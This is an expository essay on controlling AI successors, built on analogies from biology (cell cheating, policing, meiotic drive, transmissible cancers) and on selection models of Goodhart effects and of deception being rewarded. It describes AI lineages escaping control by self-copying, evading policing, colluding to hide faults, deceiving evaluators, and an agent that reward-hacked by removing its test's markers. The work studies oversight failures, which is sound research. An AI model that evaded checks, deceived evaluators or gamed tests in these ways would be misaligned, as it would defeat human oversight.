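The biologist John Maynard Smith accepted Buss's reasoning about competing cells but thought that animals had solved the problem differently. The cells of an animal that grows from a single fertilised egg are genetically identical except for new mutations. Their *relatedness* (*r*), the probability that two individuals share a gene through common descent, is therefore very nearly 1, compared with 1/2 for full siblings. A gene that makes a body cell give up its own reproduction can then spread, because the germ cells that benefit carry the same gene.

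A single-cell start also separates cheaters from the cells they exploit. Cheating cells in a mixed body live off the work of the others, but a body that grows from a cheater consists entirely of cheaters. That body does badly, and the cheating mutation tends to disappear with it.

#### Experiments with amoebae

Jennie Kuzdzal-Fick, Joan Strassmann, David Queller and a colleague tested this idea in a 2011 study of the social amoeba *Dictyostelium discoideum*. These amoebae live in soil as single cells. When food runs out, thousands of them crawl together and build a *fruiting body*, a stalk with a ball of spores on top. About 20% of the cells die to form the stalk, and the rest become spores. A strain cheats if it puts more than its share of cells into the spores.

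The researchers bred 24 lines of amoebae from one strain. In each round they mixed the spores thoroughly and put a million of them on a new plate, so that any new cheater would have cooperators around it to exploit. Walker, Sherpa and colleagues (2023) later sequenced the lines and reported the results in *Parallel evolution of the G protein-coupled receptor GrlG*. After 31 rounds, or about 290 generations, 19 of the 24 lines cheated their ancestor when the researchers mixed the two. On average, 31% of the amoebae tested could no longer build a fruiting body without others to exploit, and in one line 69% could not. Mixtures with the ancestor produced fewer spores when they contained more of these amoebae.

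These mutants might have spread for another reason, such as feeding better. To check, Walker and colleagues looked at lines that researchers had moved to new plates every 48 hours, before the amoebae could build fruiting bodies. Such mutants hardly increased in these lines, where they had no opportunity to cheat.

Washington University in St. Louis' *Close family ties keep cheaters in check, study finds* (2011) describes the other half of the study, which measured how often such cheaters arise. The team grew 90 lines for almost a thousand generations and started each round from a single randomly chosen amoeba, which left selection little chance to remove bad mutations. None of the lines lost the ability to build a fruiting body in roughly 90,000 total generations, which suggests a rate below about one in 30,000 per generation. The researchers calculated that a colony grown from one amoeba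 could go through at least 100 generations before cheating broke it down, enough to reach the size of a blue whale. They had also found no such cheaters among more than 2,000 wild strains.

Bastiaans, Debets and Aanen (2016), in *Experimental evolution reveals that high relatedness protects multicellular cooperation from cheaters*, compared high and low relatedness using two variants of a fungus, only one of which could fuse with other individuals. In the lines that could fuse, cheaters spread and the yield of spores fell about threefold on average. Cooperation stayed high in the lines that could not fuse, where relatedness was high.

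An experiment with wild strains gave a less clear result. In *Cheating does not explain selective differences at high and low relatedness* (2010), Saxer, Brock and colleagues mixed eight wild strains of the same amoeba. One strain took over all twelve populations at high relatedness, while three strains dominated all twelve at low relatedness. Cheating did not account for the difference. Wild strains differ in many ways, so relatedness is only one of the factors that determine which strain wins.

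#### Comparisons between species

In *Group Formation, Relatedness, and the Evolution of Multicellularity*, Fisher, Cornwallis and West (2013) compared 168 species to see whether relatedness affected which lineages became *obligately* multicellular, meaning that their cells can no longer complete the life cycle alone. Groups of cells form either when cells stay together after dividing, which makes the group a clone, or when separate cells come together, as in the amoebae.

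| | Cells stay together | Cells come together |
|---|---|---|
| Lineages in the comparison | 12 | 5 |
| Obligately multicellular | 9 | 0 |

Species with clonal groups also had about six times as many cell types and were about twice as likely to have sterile cells. But the sample was small, at seventeen lineages, and some large differences, such as a hundredfold difference in the number of cells per group, were not statistically significant.

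Starting every generation from a single cell seems to be less important than clonal growth itself. Howe, Cornwallis and Griffin compared 129 lineages and found that organisms that always go through a single-cell stage have no more cells or cell types than those that sometimes bud or split. Some planarian flatworms have reproduced only by splitting in two for decades in laboratories and seem as healthy as their sexual relatives. An occasional return to a single cell may be enough if harmful mutations are rare.

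#### What a reset can and cannot do

A designer could produce the same effect by periodically wiping its working systems and rebuilding them all from one copy it has checked. How often it would have to do this depends on how fast harmful differences build up. The amoebae could wait a long time because cheating mutations were rare. AI systems that learn from their work and read one another's notes might diverge much faster.

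Resets also carry a risk. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* reports a yeast experiment in which selection on clonal groups, each founded by one cell, mainly improved the group, whereas selection on groups of cells that had come together mainly made single cells grow faster. But the clonal groups also had much more *genetic drift*, or change by chance. Every member of a clonal group inherits whatever mutations the founding cell happened to have. Similarly, a designer that rebuilds everything from one copy risks spreading any hidden fault in that copy to everything it rebuilds.

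Starting from a single cell also doesn't expose every cheater. Some amoebae are *facultative* cheaters, which take more than their share when mixed with other strains but build normal fruiting bodies on their own. Walker and colleagues cite a screen that linked more than 100 genes to this kind of cheating. A successor that exploits other systems but works well alone would likewise pass any test the designer ran on one system at a time.

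#### Cancers that leave the body

A few cancers spread from one animal to another without going through the single-cell stage of an egg. *Autogenic transitions in individuality* (Rainey, 2026) discusses a venereal tumour of dogs, a facial tumour of Tasmanian devils, and cancers of clams and other shellfish. The tumour cells themselves pass between animals, in dogs mostly through mating and in devils through bites, and they outlive the animal in which they arose. Rainey regards them as genuine Darwinian populations that gather mutations and undergo selection over many generations. They have evolved ways of avoiding their hosts' defences.

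The obvious counterpart is a successor that copies itself to computers outside the designer's control. The cancers suggest that such escapes can matter even if they are very rare, because the escaped lineage has unlimited time to adapt. They also show that such a lineage need not come from outside, since each of them began as an ordinary part of a body.

Rainey also distinguishes between lineages of AI systems that replicate and a central AI that does not. A central AI could keep changing through retraining and retain its improvements, but it would have no offspring, so Rainey does not count it as a Darwinian population. A unified designer could be a central AI of this kind if it only updated itself, but the description would not apply to its successors if it built many and copied some more than others.

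### Policing

Honeybees control reproduction in a group whose members are not clones. Workers do not mate, but they can lay unfertilised eggs, which develop into males. Francis Ratnieks and Kirk Visscher showed in experiments published in 1989 that other workers recognise and remove these eggs.

Frank explains this by comparing a worker's relatedness to two kinds of male. On the scale he uses, it is 1/2 for the queen's sons and 1/4 + 1/(2*n*) for other workers' sons, where *n* is the effective number of males the queen has mated with. If she has mated once, a worker's relatedness to other workers' sons is 3/4, so she passes on more copies of her genes when those sons survive. The two values are equal at two mates. At ten mates, relatedness to other workers' sons drops to 0.3, and workers that remove other workers' eggs pass on more copies of their genes. Honeybee queens mate many times, and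 their colonies rarely contain males produced by workers. In species whose queens mate once, workers sometimes produce many of the males.

Animals have comparable controls. Abnormal cells can destroy themselves, a process called *apoptosis*. Tumour-suppressor genes limit cell division, and the immune system attacks some of the cells that escape these controls.

#### Frank's model

The evolutionary biologist Steven Frank asked when policing would evolve in a group with nobody in charge. In the model that Frank (1995), in *Mutual policing and repression of competition in the evolution of cooperative groups*, introduced, each member has two traits. Competitiveness, *z*, is the effort it puts into taking resources from its neighbours. Policing, *a*, is the effort it puts into stopping such competition, at a cost of *c* per unit. With *z̄* and *ā* as the group averages, and leaving out any direct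 cost of competing, a member's fitness *w* is:

*w* = (1 − *ca*) × [*ā* + (1 − *ā*) *z*/*z̄*] × [1 − (1 − *ā*) *z̄*]

The first factor is what the member has left after contributing to policing. The middle factor is its share of the group's resources. Because of policing, members share a fraction *ā* of those resources equally and compete for the rest. The last factor is the group's total output, which falls as unchecked competition rises.

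Without policing, the formula reduces to (*z*/*z̄*)(1 − *z̄*). In an interview about the work, *Revisiting Frank 1995* (Reflections on Papers Past, 2019), Frank says that competitiveness then settles at 1 − *r*. Clones, with *r* = 1, do not compete at all. In a group of ten unrelated members, *r* is 1/10 because the model counts each member as part of its own group. Competitiveness is then 0.9, and the group produces only a tenth of what it could.

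Now let a member begin to police a little. Fitness without policing equals *r*, so each unit of policing costs the member *cr*. It also prevents damage of 1 − *r*, the level of competition, and the member's genes recover a fraction *r* of that benefit. Policing therefore pays when *r*(1 − *r*) is greater than *cr*, which simplifies to:

*r* < 1 − *c*

Policing is most likely to evolve where relatedness is low, because close relatives already hold back from competing. Among ten unrelated members, selection favors policing if the burden it places on each member is below 0.9, but among near-clones with *r* = 0.99, the burden must be below 0.01.

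The result is compatible with the cells of a body policing one another, even though they are near-clones. Howe and colleagues point out that relatedness matters at the gene in question, not across the whole genome. A cell with a new mutation may match its neighbours everywhere else in the genome, but its relatedness to them at that gene is zero.

This matters if a unified designer consists of many copies of one model. While the copies are identical, they have little reason to watch one another, so they may have no defences when one of them changes. Unlike evolution, a designer can prepare for that change. It could make the copies check one another's work from the start, even if the checks found nothing for years.

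#### Policing by the strongest

Frank extended the model to groups whose members have unequal resources. If a member has *k* times the average, its burden from policing is effectively *c*/*k*, so even small differences lead members with more resources to do much more of the policing and those with fewer to stop. A unified designer is an extreme case because it holds almost all the resources. Policing burdens it very little, and it does not have to wait for its successors to find policing worthwhile.

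However, Frank found that if competing does not itself harm the members, they may respond to stronger policing by putting more effort into competing, much of it spent on evading the policing. He compares this to the high internal pressure of a deep-sea fish, which does no harm at depth but bursts the fish at the surface. Successors that have come through many generations of strict checks could similarly do more damage if the checks lapsed than successors that had never faced any. The problem shrinks if competing does harm the members, because they then gain nothing to offset that harm when policing blocks their efforts. A designer could add such a harm by ending the whole lineage of any system it catches competing, though that would also give systems reason to put more effort into avoiding detection.

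#### Cancer and silent clones

Cancer is the best-known example of a body failing to stop its cells from competing. Cancer cells nearly always die with their host, but selection among cells still favors them because it depends only on which cells are multiplying now.

The body's controls also do not stop a lot of selection that causes no illness. Iñigo Martincorena and colleagues found that normal human skin and oesophagus contain many *clones* (groups of cells descended from one mutant cell) that expanded because their mutations gave them an advantage. *Somatic selection shapes mutation accumulation in Citrus sinensis*, a study of orange trees, summarises the wider human evidence as showing strong signs of selection for certain mutations in both cancerous and healthy tissue, and weaker signs of selection against others.

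A designer that looks only for visible damage would miss the equivalent of these clones, such as a habit that makes a system's notes slightly more likely to be reused. Most such variants might stay harmless. But if a dangerous trait takes several changes to develop, a variant that has already spread widely has more chances to acquire the next change.

### Fair division of genes

Most animals and plants carry two versions of each gene, one from each parent, and pass on only one of them in each egg or sperm cell. *Meiosis*, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, normally gives both versions an equal chance. In the 1970s the biologist Egbert Leigh pointed out that a gene with no advantage over its partner can leave more copies only if the organism has more offspring, which also benefits all the other genes. Frank compares this to the "veil of ignorance" of the philosopher John Rawls,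 who asked what rules people would choose for society if they did not know what position they would occupy.

Some genes get around the fair division, and biologists call this *meiotic drive*. A well-known example is the *t* haplotype of the house mouse, a block of genes on one chromosome. A male with one copy passes it to far more than half of his offspring, but males with two copies are sterile.

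A driving gene can spread even if it does considerable harm. Suppose it reaches 90% of a carrier's offspring instead of 50%, and each animal has two surviving offspring on average. An ordinary gene leaves one copy per carrier, while the driving gene leaves 1.8. Even if it cuts carriers' offspring by 40%, it still leaves 1.08 copies, so it keeps spreading. Harmful genes close to it on the chromosome can spread with it.

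This harms the other genes, so selection favours any that suppress the driver. Leigh likened the result to a "parliament of genes" that prevents a few members from profiting at the expense of the rest. Suppression keeps meiosis fair in most cases, but drive still turns up repeatedly.

A designer could achieve a similar fairness with a lottery, choosing at random among the candidates that meet a fixed standard instead of keeping the highest scorer. If 20 out of 100 candidates pass, each of those 20 has a 5% chance of being chosen. A candidate that would pass anyway gains nothing by exaggerating its results, and one that would have failed gains at most about a 5% chance. Frank describes a natural version, in which a host randomises which of its microbes get into the next host, so traits that serve only to beat other microbes gradually disappear.

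The lottery would slow improvement, because the best candidate would have no better chance than one that barely passes. It could also fail as meiosis does, if a candidate found a way to influence the draw. A single AI designer also has no equivalent of the parliament of genes. When one gene in a genome cheats, thousands of others lose, and a mutation in any of them might stop it. The designer has only the safeguards it has thought of. A coalition of AI systems is somewhat closer to a genome, since each member loses if another fills the next generation with its own copies.

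### Short-lived and lasting selection

Even when the body's controls fail, they usually limit how far selection among its cells can go. Howe and colleagues give three reasons why ordinary cancers evolve only simple adaptations. A cancer dies with its host, so it has no time to evolve anything as complex as an eye. Conditions inside a tumour vary from place to place and keep changing, so selection does not favour the same traits for long. Successful mutants also cannot usually spread to other bodies.

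A designer could copy two of these limits by giving its working systems short lives and isolating them from one another. Keeping selection from pushing steadily in one direction would be harder, because a fixed selection criterion creates that steady push. The designer could vary its tests from round to round, but only as far as the new tests still measured what it wanted.

None of these limits applies inside the germline. A mutation that spreads in the testis, or a gene that biases meiosis in its own favor, passes to offspring and can persist in later generations. In nature, the most harmful of these variants disappear because their carriers leave fewer descendants than non-carriers. A unified designer has no rivals and only one line of replacements, so if a faulty variant took over that line, there would be no healthier line to outcompete it.

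## Mathematical models of selection when one agent chooses the successors

Observations of animals show that control over reproduction sometimes works and sometimes fails, but calculating how much change a designer should expect from a test of a given quality requires a model. In 2023, the economist Tyler Cowen complained in Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* that Hendrycks's argument had no model, and he asked for one with two features. First, people would mostly copy and recommend AI systems that please them, so the systems would evolve to please, at least in the early days. Second, people could give AI systems contracts that reward good work, as employers do, and stop investing in any that shirk.

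Two models published in 2026 come close to having the first feature because both include an evaluator that favours some systems over others, but neither includes contracts. An older equation that separates selection from every other source of change makes both models easier to follow.

### The Price equation

The Price equation, which George Price derived around 1970, splits the change in a trait's average value from one generation to the next into two parts. The *selection term* is the covariance between the trait and fitness, which is positive if members of the population with more of the trait tend to leave more offspring. The *transmission term* is the average difference in the trait between parents and their offspring, with each parent weighted by its number of offspring.

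Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, derives it from definitions alone. Suppose type *i* makes up a share *qᵢ* of the parents and has trait value *zᵢ*. Its relative fitness *wᵢ* is the factor by which its share grows, so its offspring make up a share *qᵢwᵢ* of the next generation. Relative fitness averages 1, because the shares must still add up to 1. If the offspring differ from their parents by Δ*zᵢ*, the change in the average is:

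Δ*z̄* = Σ *qᵢwᵢ*(*zᵢ* + Δ*zᵢ*) − Σ *qᵢzᵢ*

Multiplying out the first sum gives:

Δ*z̄* = [Σ *qᵢwᵢzᵢ* − Σ *qᵢzᵢ*] + Σ *qᵢwᵢ*Δ*zᵢ*

The part in square brackets is the average of *w* times *z*, minus the average of *z*. Since *w* averages 1, this is the covariance of *w* and *z*. With E for an average over the parents, the result is:

Δ*z̄* = Cov(*w*, *z*) + E(*w*Δ*z*)

Suppose half of a population has trait value *z* = 0 and fitness 1, and the other half has a trait, such as a habit of double-checking work, with *z* = 1 and fitness 1.5. Average fitness is 1.25, so the relative fitnesses *w* are 0.8 and 1.2. The average of *wz* is ½ × 1.2 = 0.6 and the average of *z* is 0.5, which makes the covariance 0.1. If offspring are exact copies, the transmission term is zero and the mean of *z* rises from 0.5 to 0.6. After ten generations it is 0.98. The arithmetic is the same whether double-checkers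 leave more copies because they survive better or because a designer orders more of them.

The Price equation reflects all three of Lewontin's conditions for natural selection. Its covariance term is zero if every member of the population has the same trait value or the same fitness. If offspring resemble their own parents no more than they resemble other parents, the transmission term cancels the change due to selection.

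Some biologists find the equation empty because it is true by definition and predicts nothing. Gardner mentions critics who compare it to a footballer who, when asked how the team will win, says it will score more goals than the other side. Gardner replies that this is useful to anyone who doesn't yet know the aim of the game. The equation can't predict what a designer's successors will be like, but it shows that stopping selection removes only one of the two ways they can change.

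### Change without selection

Suppose a designer gives every variant the same number of copies, so every *w* is 1 and the selection term is zero. Suppose also that each successor scores 0.01 higher than the system that wrote it on some continuous scale, such as how confidently it reports uncertain results. This is a *transmission bias*, a systematic difference between parents and offspring that arises in copying or redesign. Nobody would notice a change of 0.01, but after 100 generations the average has risen by 1. If the scale is in standard deviations, the typical system is then more confident than 84% of the original ones.

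The direction of the errors matters more than their size. If each redesign randomly raised or lowered confidence by 0.01, most of the errors would cancel, and after 100 generations a lineage would typically be only about 0.1 from where it started.

The transmission term is usually close to zero for genes. Nettle (2020), in *Selection, adaptation, inheritance and design in human culture*, explains that this is because DNA copying is faithful, meiosis is fair, and mutations are random with respect to what would be useful. People, by contrast, make consistent changes to what they pass on. Nettle simulated 1,000 singers over 20 generations, with each newcomer learning from five singers of the previous generation, and measured how complex the songs were.

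| Which singers attract more learners | What learners do to the songs | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Those with simpler songs | Copy them without bias | Songs become simpler |
| No pattern | Simplify them slightly | Songs become simpler |
| Those with more complex songs | Simplify them more strongly | Songs become simpler |

The three graphs of average complexity look almost identical, although the last population was under selection for complexity throughout, so the average alone doesn't show how selection was acting. A designer could misread its own records in the same way. If its successors grow less cautious over time, the test may favor recklessness, or it may favor caution but restore less of it than each redesign loses. Changing the test would address the cause directly only in the first case.

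Nettle also describes laboratory experiments called transmission chains, in which one person hears a story and retells it to the next, who retells that version in turn. Everyone has exactly one successor, so selection is impossible. The material still changes in consistent directions, and after a few retellings it often has little in common with the original. In chains that pass on artificial languages, regular grammar appears without anyone planning it.

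A unified designer that replaces itself with one successor at a time also forms a chain. It may hold a tournament to choose each successor, in which case selection takes place among the candidates. But each designer has exactly one successor, so when change is measured from one designer to the next, all of it belongs to the transmission term, including the effect of the tournament. Whether Darwinian selection has ended therefore depends partly on whether one counts the candidates or only the designers. Nettle would reserve "Darwinian" for cases in which good design comes mostly from selection, and associates Lamarck with cases in which it comes mostly from transmission. By that standard, evolution would no longer be Darwinian if a designer could write excellent successors directly, but its successors could still drift in any direction.

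A designer could also avoid having a population at all and simply keep training one system. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, extends the equation to this case:

Δ*θ* = *Mf* + *b* + *ξ*

Here *θ* stands for a list of traits, or for the weights of a neural network. The force *f* is the slope of performance with respect to each trait, *M* sets how far each trait moves in response, *b* is bias, and *ξ* is random noise. In a population, *M* is the table of variances and covariances among the traits. As the population narrows to a single point, the formula becomes that of gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, which adjusts the weights in the direction that improves the score. So a designer that never copies or deletes anything still pushes its one system towards traits that raise the score. Frank presents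 the law as a mathematical structure, not an empirical hypothesis, so it doesn't determine which term will be largest in a real system.

### What the highest score contains

The designer in the earlier example builds 100 candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. In this model, the candidates' real worth follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Each score is the candidate's real worth plus evaluator error, which follows the same distribution and is independent of worth. These assumptions are enough to calculate the winner's expected real worth.

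Worth and error each have a variance of 1, and variances add, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 100 draws from a normal distribution averages about 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, so the top score averages 2.51 × 1.41, or about 3.5. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the formula for dividing such a score between worth and error in proportion to their variances. The variances are equal here, so each accounts for about 1.8.

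The tournament did better than picking a candidate at random, which would have given a worth of 0 on average. But the winner's true worth is only half its test score, and with a perfect test the winner would have been worth 2.5.

The designer could make the test more accurate or build more candidates:

| Candidates | Standard deviation of the error | Top score | Real worth | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
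| 100 | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 5.4 | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 100 | 0.5 | 2.8 | 2.2 | 0.6 |

Building a hundred times as many candidates produces a better winner, but the winner's score also overstates its true worth by more. Halving the measurement error improves the winner slightly less and removes most of the overstatement.

The test in this example is unbiased, meaning its errors average zero across all the candidates. But as *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains, selecting the highest of several unbiased estimates introduces bias, because the highest score probably includes a positive error. A designer that knew the two variances could correct for this by halving every score, though *Embedded Agency* notes that the proper correction is often too hard to compute. In this example, even a perfect correction would only keep the designer from overestimating the winner. It would not change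 which candidate wins, because halving all 100 scores preserves their order.

Over many rounds, the result depends largely on whether the test's error is heritable. Some of the error may be luck, such as questions that happened to suit one candidate, which the next generation does not inherit. But some may come from a heritable trait that the test scores too highly, such as a habit of sounding certain. Suppose all the error is heritable, and each winner becomes the starting point for 100 new candidates that vary as widely as the first hundred. Real worth and the error then each rise by about 1.8 per round. After ten rounds, real worth has risen by about 18, but test scores have risen by about 35. Retesting the finalists with fresh questions would remove the error due to luck but not the error due to the heritable trait.

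So a single designer still selects for whatever raises scores on its test, even without free competition among its successors. The harm depends on the trait. A lineage that sounds too certain is a nuisance, but one that is good at hiding its failures could be dangerous.

### When more candidates make the choice worse

In the normal example, a larger tournament always gives a better winner, but this depends on extreme errors being very rare. Suppose instead that one candidate in 10,000, regardless of its real worth, finds a flaw in the test and scores 100. In a tournament of 100, the chance that any candidate finds the flaw is only 1%. With 10,000 candidates the chance is 63%, and the winner's average worth falls to about 1.0. With 100,000 candidates at least one is almost certain to find it, and the winner is on average about as good as a candidate picked at random.

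Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso proved general results of this kind in *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024). (Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) If error is independent of worth and *light-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are as rare, or nearly as rare, as in a bell curve, then demanding ever higher scores raises real worth without limit, provided worth has no upper limit. If error is *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are more common, and worth has lighter tails than error, the worth of the candidates that pass eventually falls back to that of an average candidate.

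Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, worked out what happens as candidates increase in number when worth does have an upper limit:

| Kind of error | Real worth of the winner |
|---|---|
| Normal | Rises towards the maximum |
| Laplace, whose extremes thin out more slowly | Levels off above the average |
| Heavy-tailed | Returns to the average |
| Normal, but most variable for poor candidates | Can end below the average |

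A designer may not detect the last case with the usual checks. In the simulations, scores with a ranking accuracy as high as 83% still led to worse choices as the number of candidates grew. Gui and colleagues also proved that a fault confined to a small top fraction of scores stays almost invisible until the number of candidates approaches one divided by that fraction. A designer that has run hundreds of tournaments with 100 candidates each may therefore know little about what a tournament with a million candidates would select.

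For thick-tailed errors, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) calculates how accurate a test needs to be. If the score and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, selecting a smaller group than the top 49% can be counterproductive. Safely selecting the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. In the normal-distribution example above, selecting the best one in 100 works well enough with a correlation of only 0.71.

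Error may also depend on worth. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) shows that when both are normally distributed, selection still improves worth as long as worth varies more than error, even if the two are correlated. If error varies more, selection can reduce worth. Suppose weaker candidates tend to have their worth overestimated by the test, so that error has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of −0.8 with worth. The top scorer among 100 candidates then scores 3.4 on average, but its worth averages 1.1 below that of a random candidate.

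Evidence from existing systems is fairly reassuring. Gui and colleagues used trained scoring models to pick the best answer from public collections of language model answers, with 32 answers to each question. Adding candidates seldom made the choice worse, and every case where it did was in code generation. Kwa and colleagues found that scores from a few open scoring models looked light-tailed, though they suspect that a score's error and the answer's worth are not independent in practice. Both studies are about choosing among answers, which cannot study the test and adapt to it as a successor might.

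### Harris's tree of programs

A successor can also build successors of its own, which an answer can't. Harris models a population of AI systems that design their own descendants, while a controller decides which systems get resources.

Harris thinks the fitness landscape, which populations cross by small, reversible mutations, fails as a model for AI because a single redesign can change almost everything. A lineage will practically never return to an earlier design, since the number of different programs that fit into a terabyte of memory has about 2.4 trillion digits. Harris therefore uses a tree that only branches forward. Each point on the tree is a program, with branches to the programs it might design and a probability for each branch. These probabilities depend only on how the parent program works, and the controller can't alter them. The controller sets only the fitness function,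 which in this model determines how much computing power each program's descendants receive.

A program's long-run success depends on the fitness of its descendants rather than its own. Suppose program A has fitness 2 but all its descendants have fitness 1, while program B has fitness 1 and its descendants have fitness 1.5. After one generation, A's line is twice as large as B's. B's line is ahead by 2.25 to 2 after three generations, and by 58 to 2 after eleven.

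Harris measures this with the *lineage exponent*, a lineage's average growth factor per generation in the long run. It is the geometric mean, over all generations, of the average fitness within each generation. The exponent is 1 for A and 1.5 for B. Some lineages fluctuate too much to have a single exponent. A program's descendants can never have a higher exponent than the program itself, because its exponent already includes the best of their lines. If every program has an exponent, only branches that keep the first program's full exponent can hold more than a negligible share in the long run.

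A designer that keeps whichever candidate performs best today would choose A. To find B, it would have to test what the candidates build, and preferably what those systems build in turn.

The assumptions so far do not guarantee that fitness will increase. In the simplest tree, every program has exactly one possible successor, so there are no alternatives for selection to act on, and fitness can change in any way, including falling towards zero. A designer that deletes its old version after every replacement is in this position. Its only protection is to design and test each successor carefully.

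### The locking condition

Harris looked for a condition that would rule out such a decline. A mild one is that every program has at least some fixed chance, *η*, of producing a successor at least as fit as itself. Long-run growth per generation then cannot fall below *η* times the highest fitness any program can reach, but average fitness may still rise and fall indefinitely.

*η-locking* is a stronger condition that requires every program to have a chance of at least *η* of producing a locked copy, which has the same fitness and produces only copies of itself. Harris proves that if fitness also has an upper limit, average fitness converges to the highest reachable value and almost all programs end up with fitness close to that value.

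The proof compares growth rates. Suppose the highest reachable fitness is 2, *η* is 0.1, and the threshold is 1.9. Once some program exceeds the threshold, its locked copies multiply by more than 1.9 in every generation. Programs below the threshold multiply by at most 1.9. Unlocked programs above it lose a tenth of their offspring to the locked group, so even with fitness 2 they each add only 1.8 offspring to the rest of the population. The locked group therefore takes over, and a similar argument works for a threshold of 1.99 or 1.999. The theorem fails if fitness has no upper limit, because a new program can then outweigh everything before it and still have mostly useless offspring.

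For a designer, locking would mean keeping exact copies of proven systems in service while trying out new ones, and allocating resources to both by the same standard. This precaution takes little effort with software and is impossible for animals.

The theorem is about fitness, which is whatever the controller rewards. Harris shows that if the average worth of programs varies smoothly with their fitness and stays within limits, that average settles at the value associated with the highest fitness, which may be good or bad. If a single faulty program could cause a catastrophe, the few programs not yet near the highest fitness could do more harm than all the others do good.

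### Rewards for deception

Harris next treats fitness as the sum of two parts, one from genuine capability and one from deceiving the evaluators. The parts evolve independently, so deceptive and honest systems are equally good at designing capable successors. If capability can contribute up to 10 and deception up to 3, the highest possible total is 13, and a program reaches it only with the maximum of both. Under locking, average fitness converges to the highest total, so capability and deception both converge to their maximum.

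The size of the reward for deception affects only how long this takes. If deception could add just 0.1, a deceptive line would multiply by 10.1 per generation and an equally capable honest line by 10, a difference of 1%. Starting from equal numbers, the deceptive line would outnumber the honest one by 100 to 1 after about 460 generations. That would take about 460 years if the designer rebuilt its systems once a year, but less than three weeks if it did so every hour.

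As in the earlier example of misleading reports, the outcome depends heavily on how often the evaluators catch deceivers. If deception lowers fitness on balance, the same theorem implies that it falls to its minimum. The assumption that deception and capability are independent may also be wrong. More capable systems might be better at deceiving, or the effort of keeping up a deception might make a system worse at its work.

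### From a human controller to an AI

Harris's controllers are human, but none of the proofs depends on this. Under the same conditions, an AI designer that rewards successors for convincing it would end up with successors that are as capable and convincing as possible. The designer might be a much better judge than a person, but that helps less if even a 1% advantage is enough.

The model fits a unified designer less well in other respects. Its human controller has no influence on the designs that AI systems propose, whereas a unified designer may both write its successors and judge them. A blind spot that lets a fault into the design could then also keep the designer from detecting it in testing.

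The model also assumes that a locked copy keeps its fitness forever, which is true of an exact copy only if the controller keeps scoring it in the same way. When a unified designer replaces itself, the new designer may have slightly different goals. Systems that served the original goals perfectly could then lose their resources without having changed, and the convergence theorem would no longer apply.

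Harris acknowledges that the model is extremely simplified. Its programs do not communicate, form coalitions or act strategically towards one another, and they don't adjust their designs to what the controller does. Real successors might do all of these things, for instance by agreeing not to report one another's faults. The tree also rules out merging two lineages or reusing parts of an old system. A designer would certainly want to do both, since they could recover useful traits from failed lines.

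As a remedy, Harris suggests basing reproduction on purely objective criteria, such as performance on a well-defined computational task, instead of on anyone's judgement. A system would then gain nothing by persuading an evaluator. For example, a mathematical proof checker accepts valid proofs and rejects invalid ones, however persuasive the accompanying text is.

Systems can game objective criteria too. Harris concedes that automated scoring would still allow *reward hacking*, in which a system raises its score without doing what the score is meant to measure, and claims only that it would not specifically favour deceiving people. But reward hacking can be close to deception. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, one agent earned a perfect score by removing the markers that the test used to detect made-up tool use. This hid a fault, although no human judge was involved. Objective tests also exist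 mainly for abilities such as mathematics and programming. A designer that used only these tests would not select for honesty or obedience, and its successors might lose both through transmission bias.

### Three ways of adapting

In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) study how fast evolution reaches the end point that Harris asks about. In their model, every individual chooses between two actions, and the environment, which is the same for everyone, determines which action succeeds. Individuals that choose the action that fails leave no offspring. If the first action succeeds 60% of the time, the fastest-growing lineage is one in which 60% of members choose it. A lineage in which everyone chose it would die out the first time it failed.

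The environment then changes. The first action used to succeed 40% of the time and now succeeds 60% of the time. One individual in 10,000 happens to behave in the new best way already. The rest still follow the old pattern and therefore grow more slowly than they could. Lo and Zhao simulated three mechanisms and counted the generations until the population had eliminated 99% of this loss:

| Mechanism | How the poorly adapted majority changes | Generations |
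|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | It keeps its behaviour, and the well-adapted minority slowly outgrows it | 145 |
| Lamarckian | It learns, closes 10% of the remaining gap per generation and passes this on | 22 |
| Agent-directed | It also tries out a variant that closes up to half of the gap before learning | 6.2 |

The Lamarckian figure is easy to check. If each generation closes a tenth of the gap, about 10% of it remains after 22 generations. Lost growth is roughly proportional to the square of the gap, so about 1% of the original loss remains.

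In terms of the Price equation, the Darwinian population changes entirely through the selection term, and the other two change mostly through the transmission term. With these numbers, learning beats natural selection in the long run only if it closes more than about 8% of the gap per generation. But selection, unlike learning, depends on a well-adapted minority becoming common, which takes time, and it has no effect if there is no such minority.

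An agent in the third group can try several variants per generation and keep the best. Ten variants reduce the time to 3.9 generations. Adding variants always shortens the time, though by less and less, so an agent that cares only about speed has no reason to stop. Lo and Zhao cite OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow, in which around 10,000 AI agents working at once reached a solution in about 88 hours.

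#### Adapting to the wrong target

All this assumes that the evaluator knows which behaviour is best. Lo and Zhao also analyse an evaluator with the wrong target. The agent approaches that target exactly as fast as it would have approached the right one, and its measured performance keeps improving. With more variants, the agent only reaches the wrong behaviour sooner.

The population still recovers in this model, because natural selection depends on real outcomes rather than the evaluator's judgments. The small lineage that behaved correctly from the start grows slightly faster and eventually takes over, though this can be very slow. If the right value is 60% and the evaluator aims for 55%, the correct lineage grows only about 0.5% faster per generation. Starting from one in 10,000, it needs roughly 1,800 generations to make up half the population, while the agents settle near the wrong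 target in only a handful of generations.

A unified designer would lack even this slow correction, because its evaluation replaces natural selection instead of working alongside it. The designer would give the correct lineage a low score and delete it. In this model, complete control removes the only process that could have corrected the designer's mistake without anyone having to notice it.

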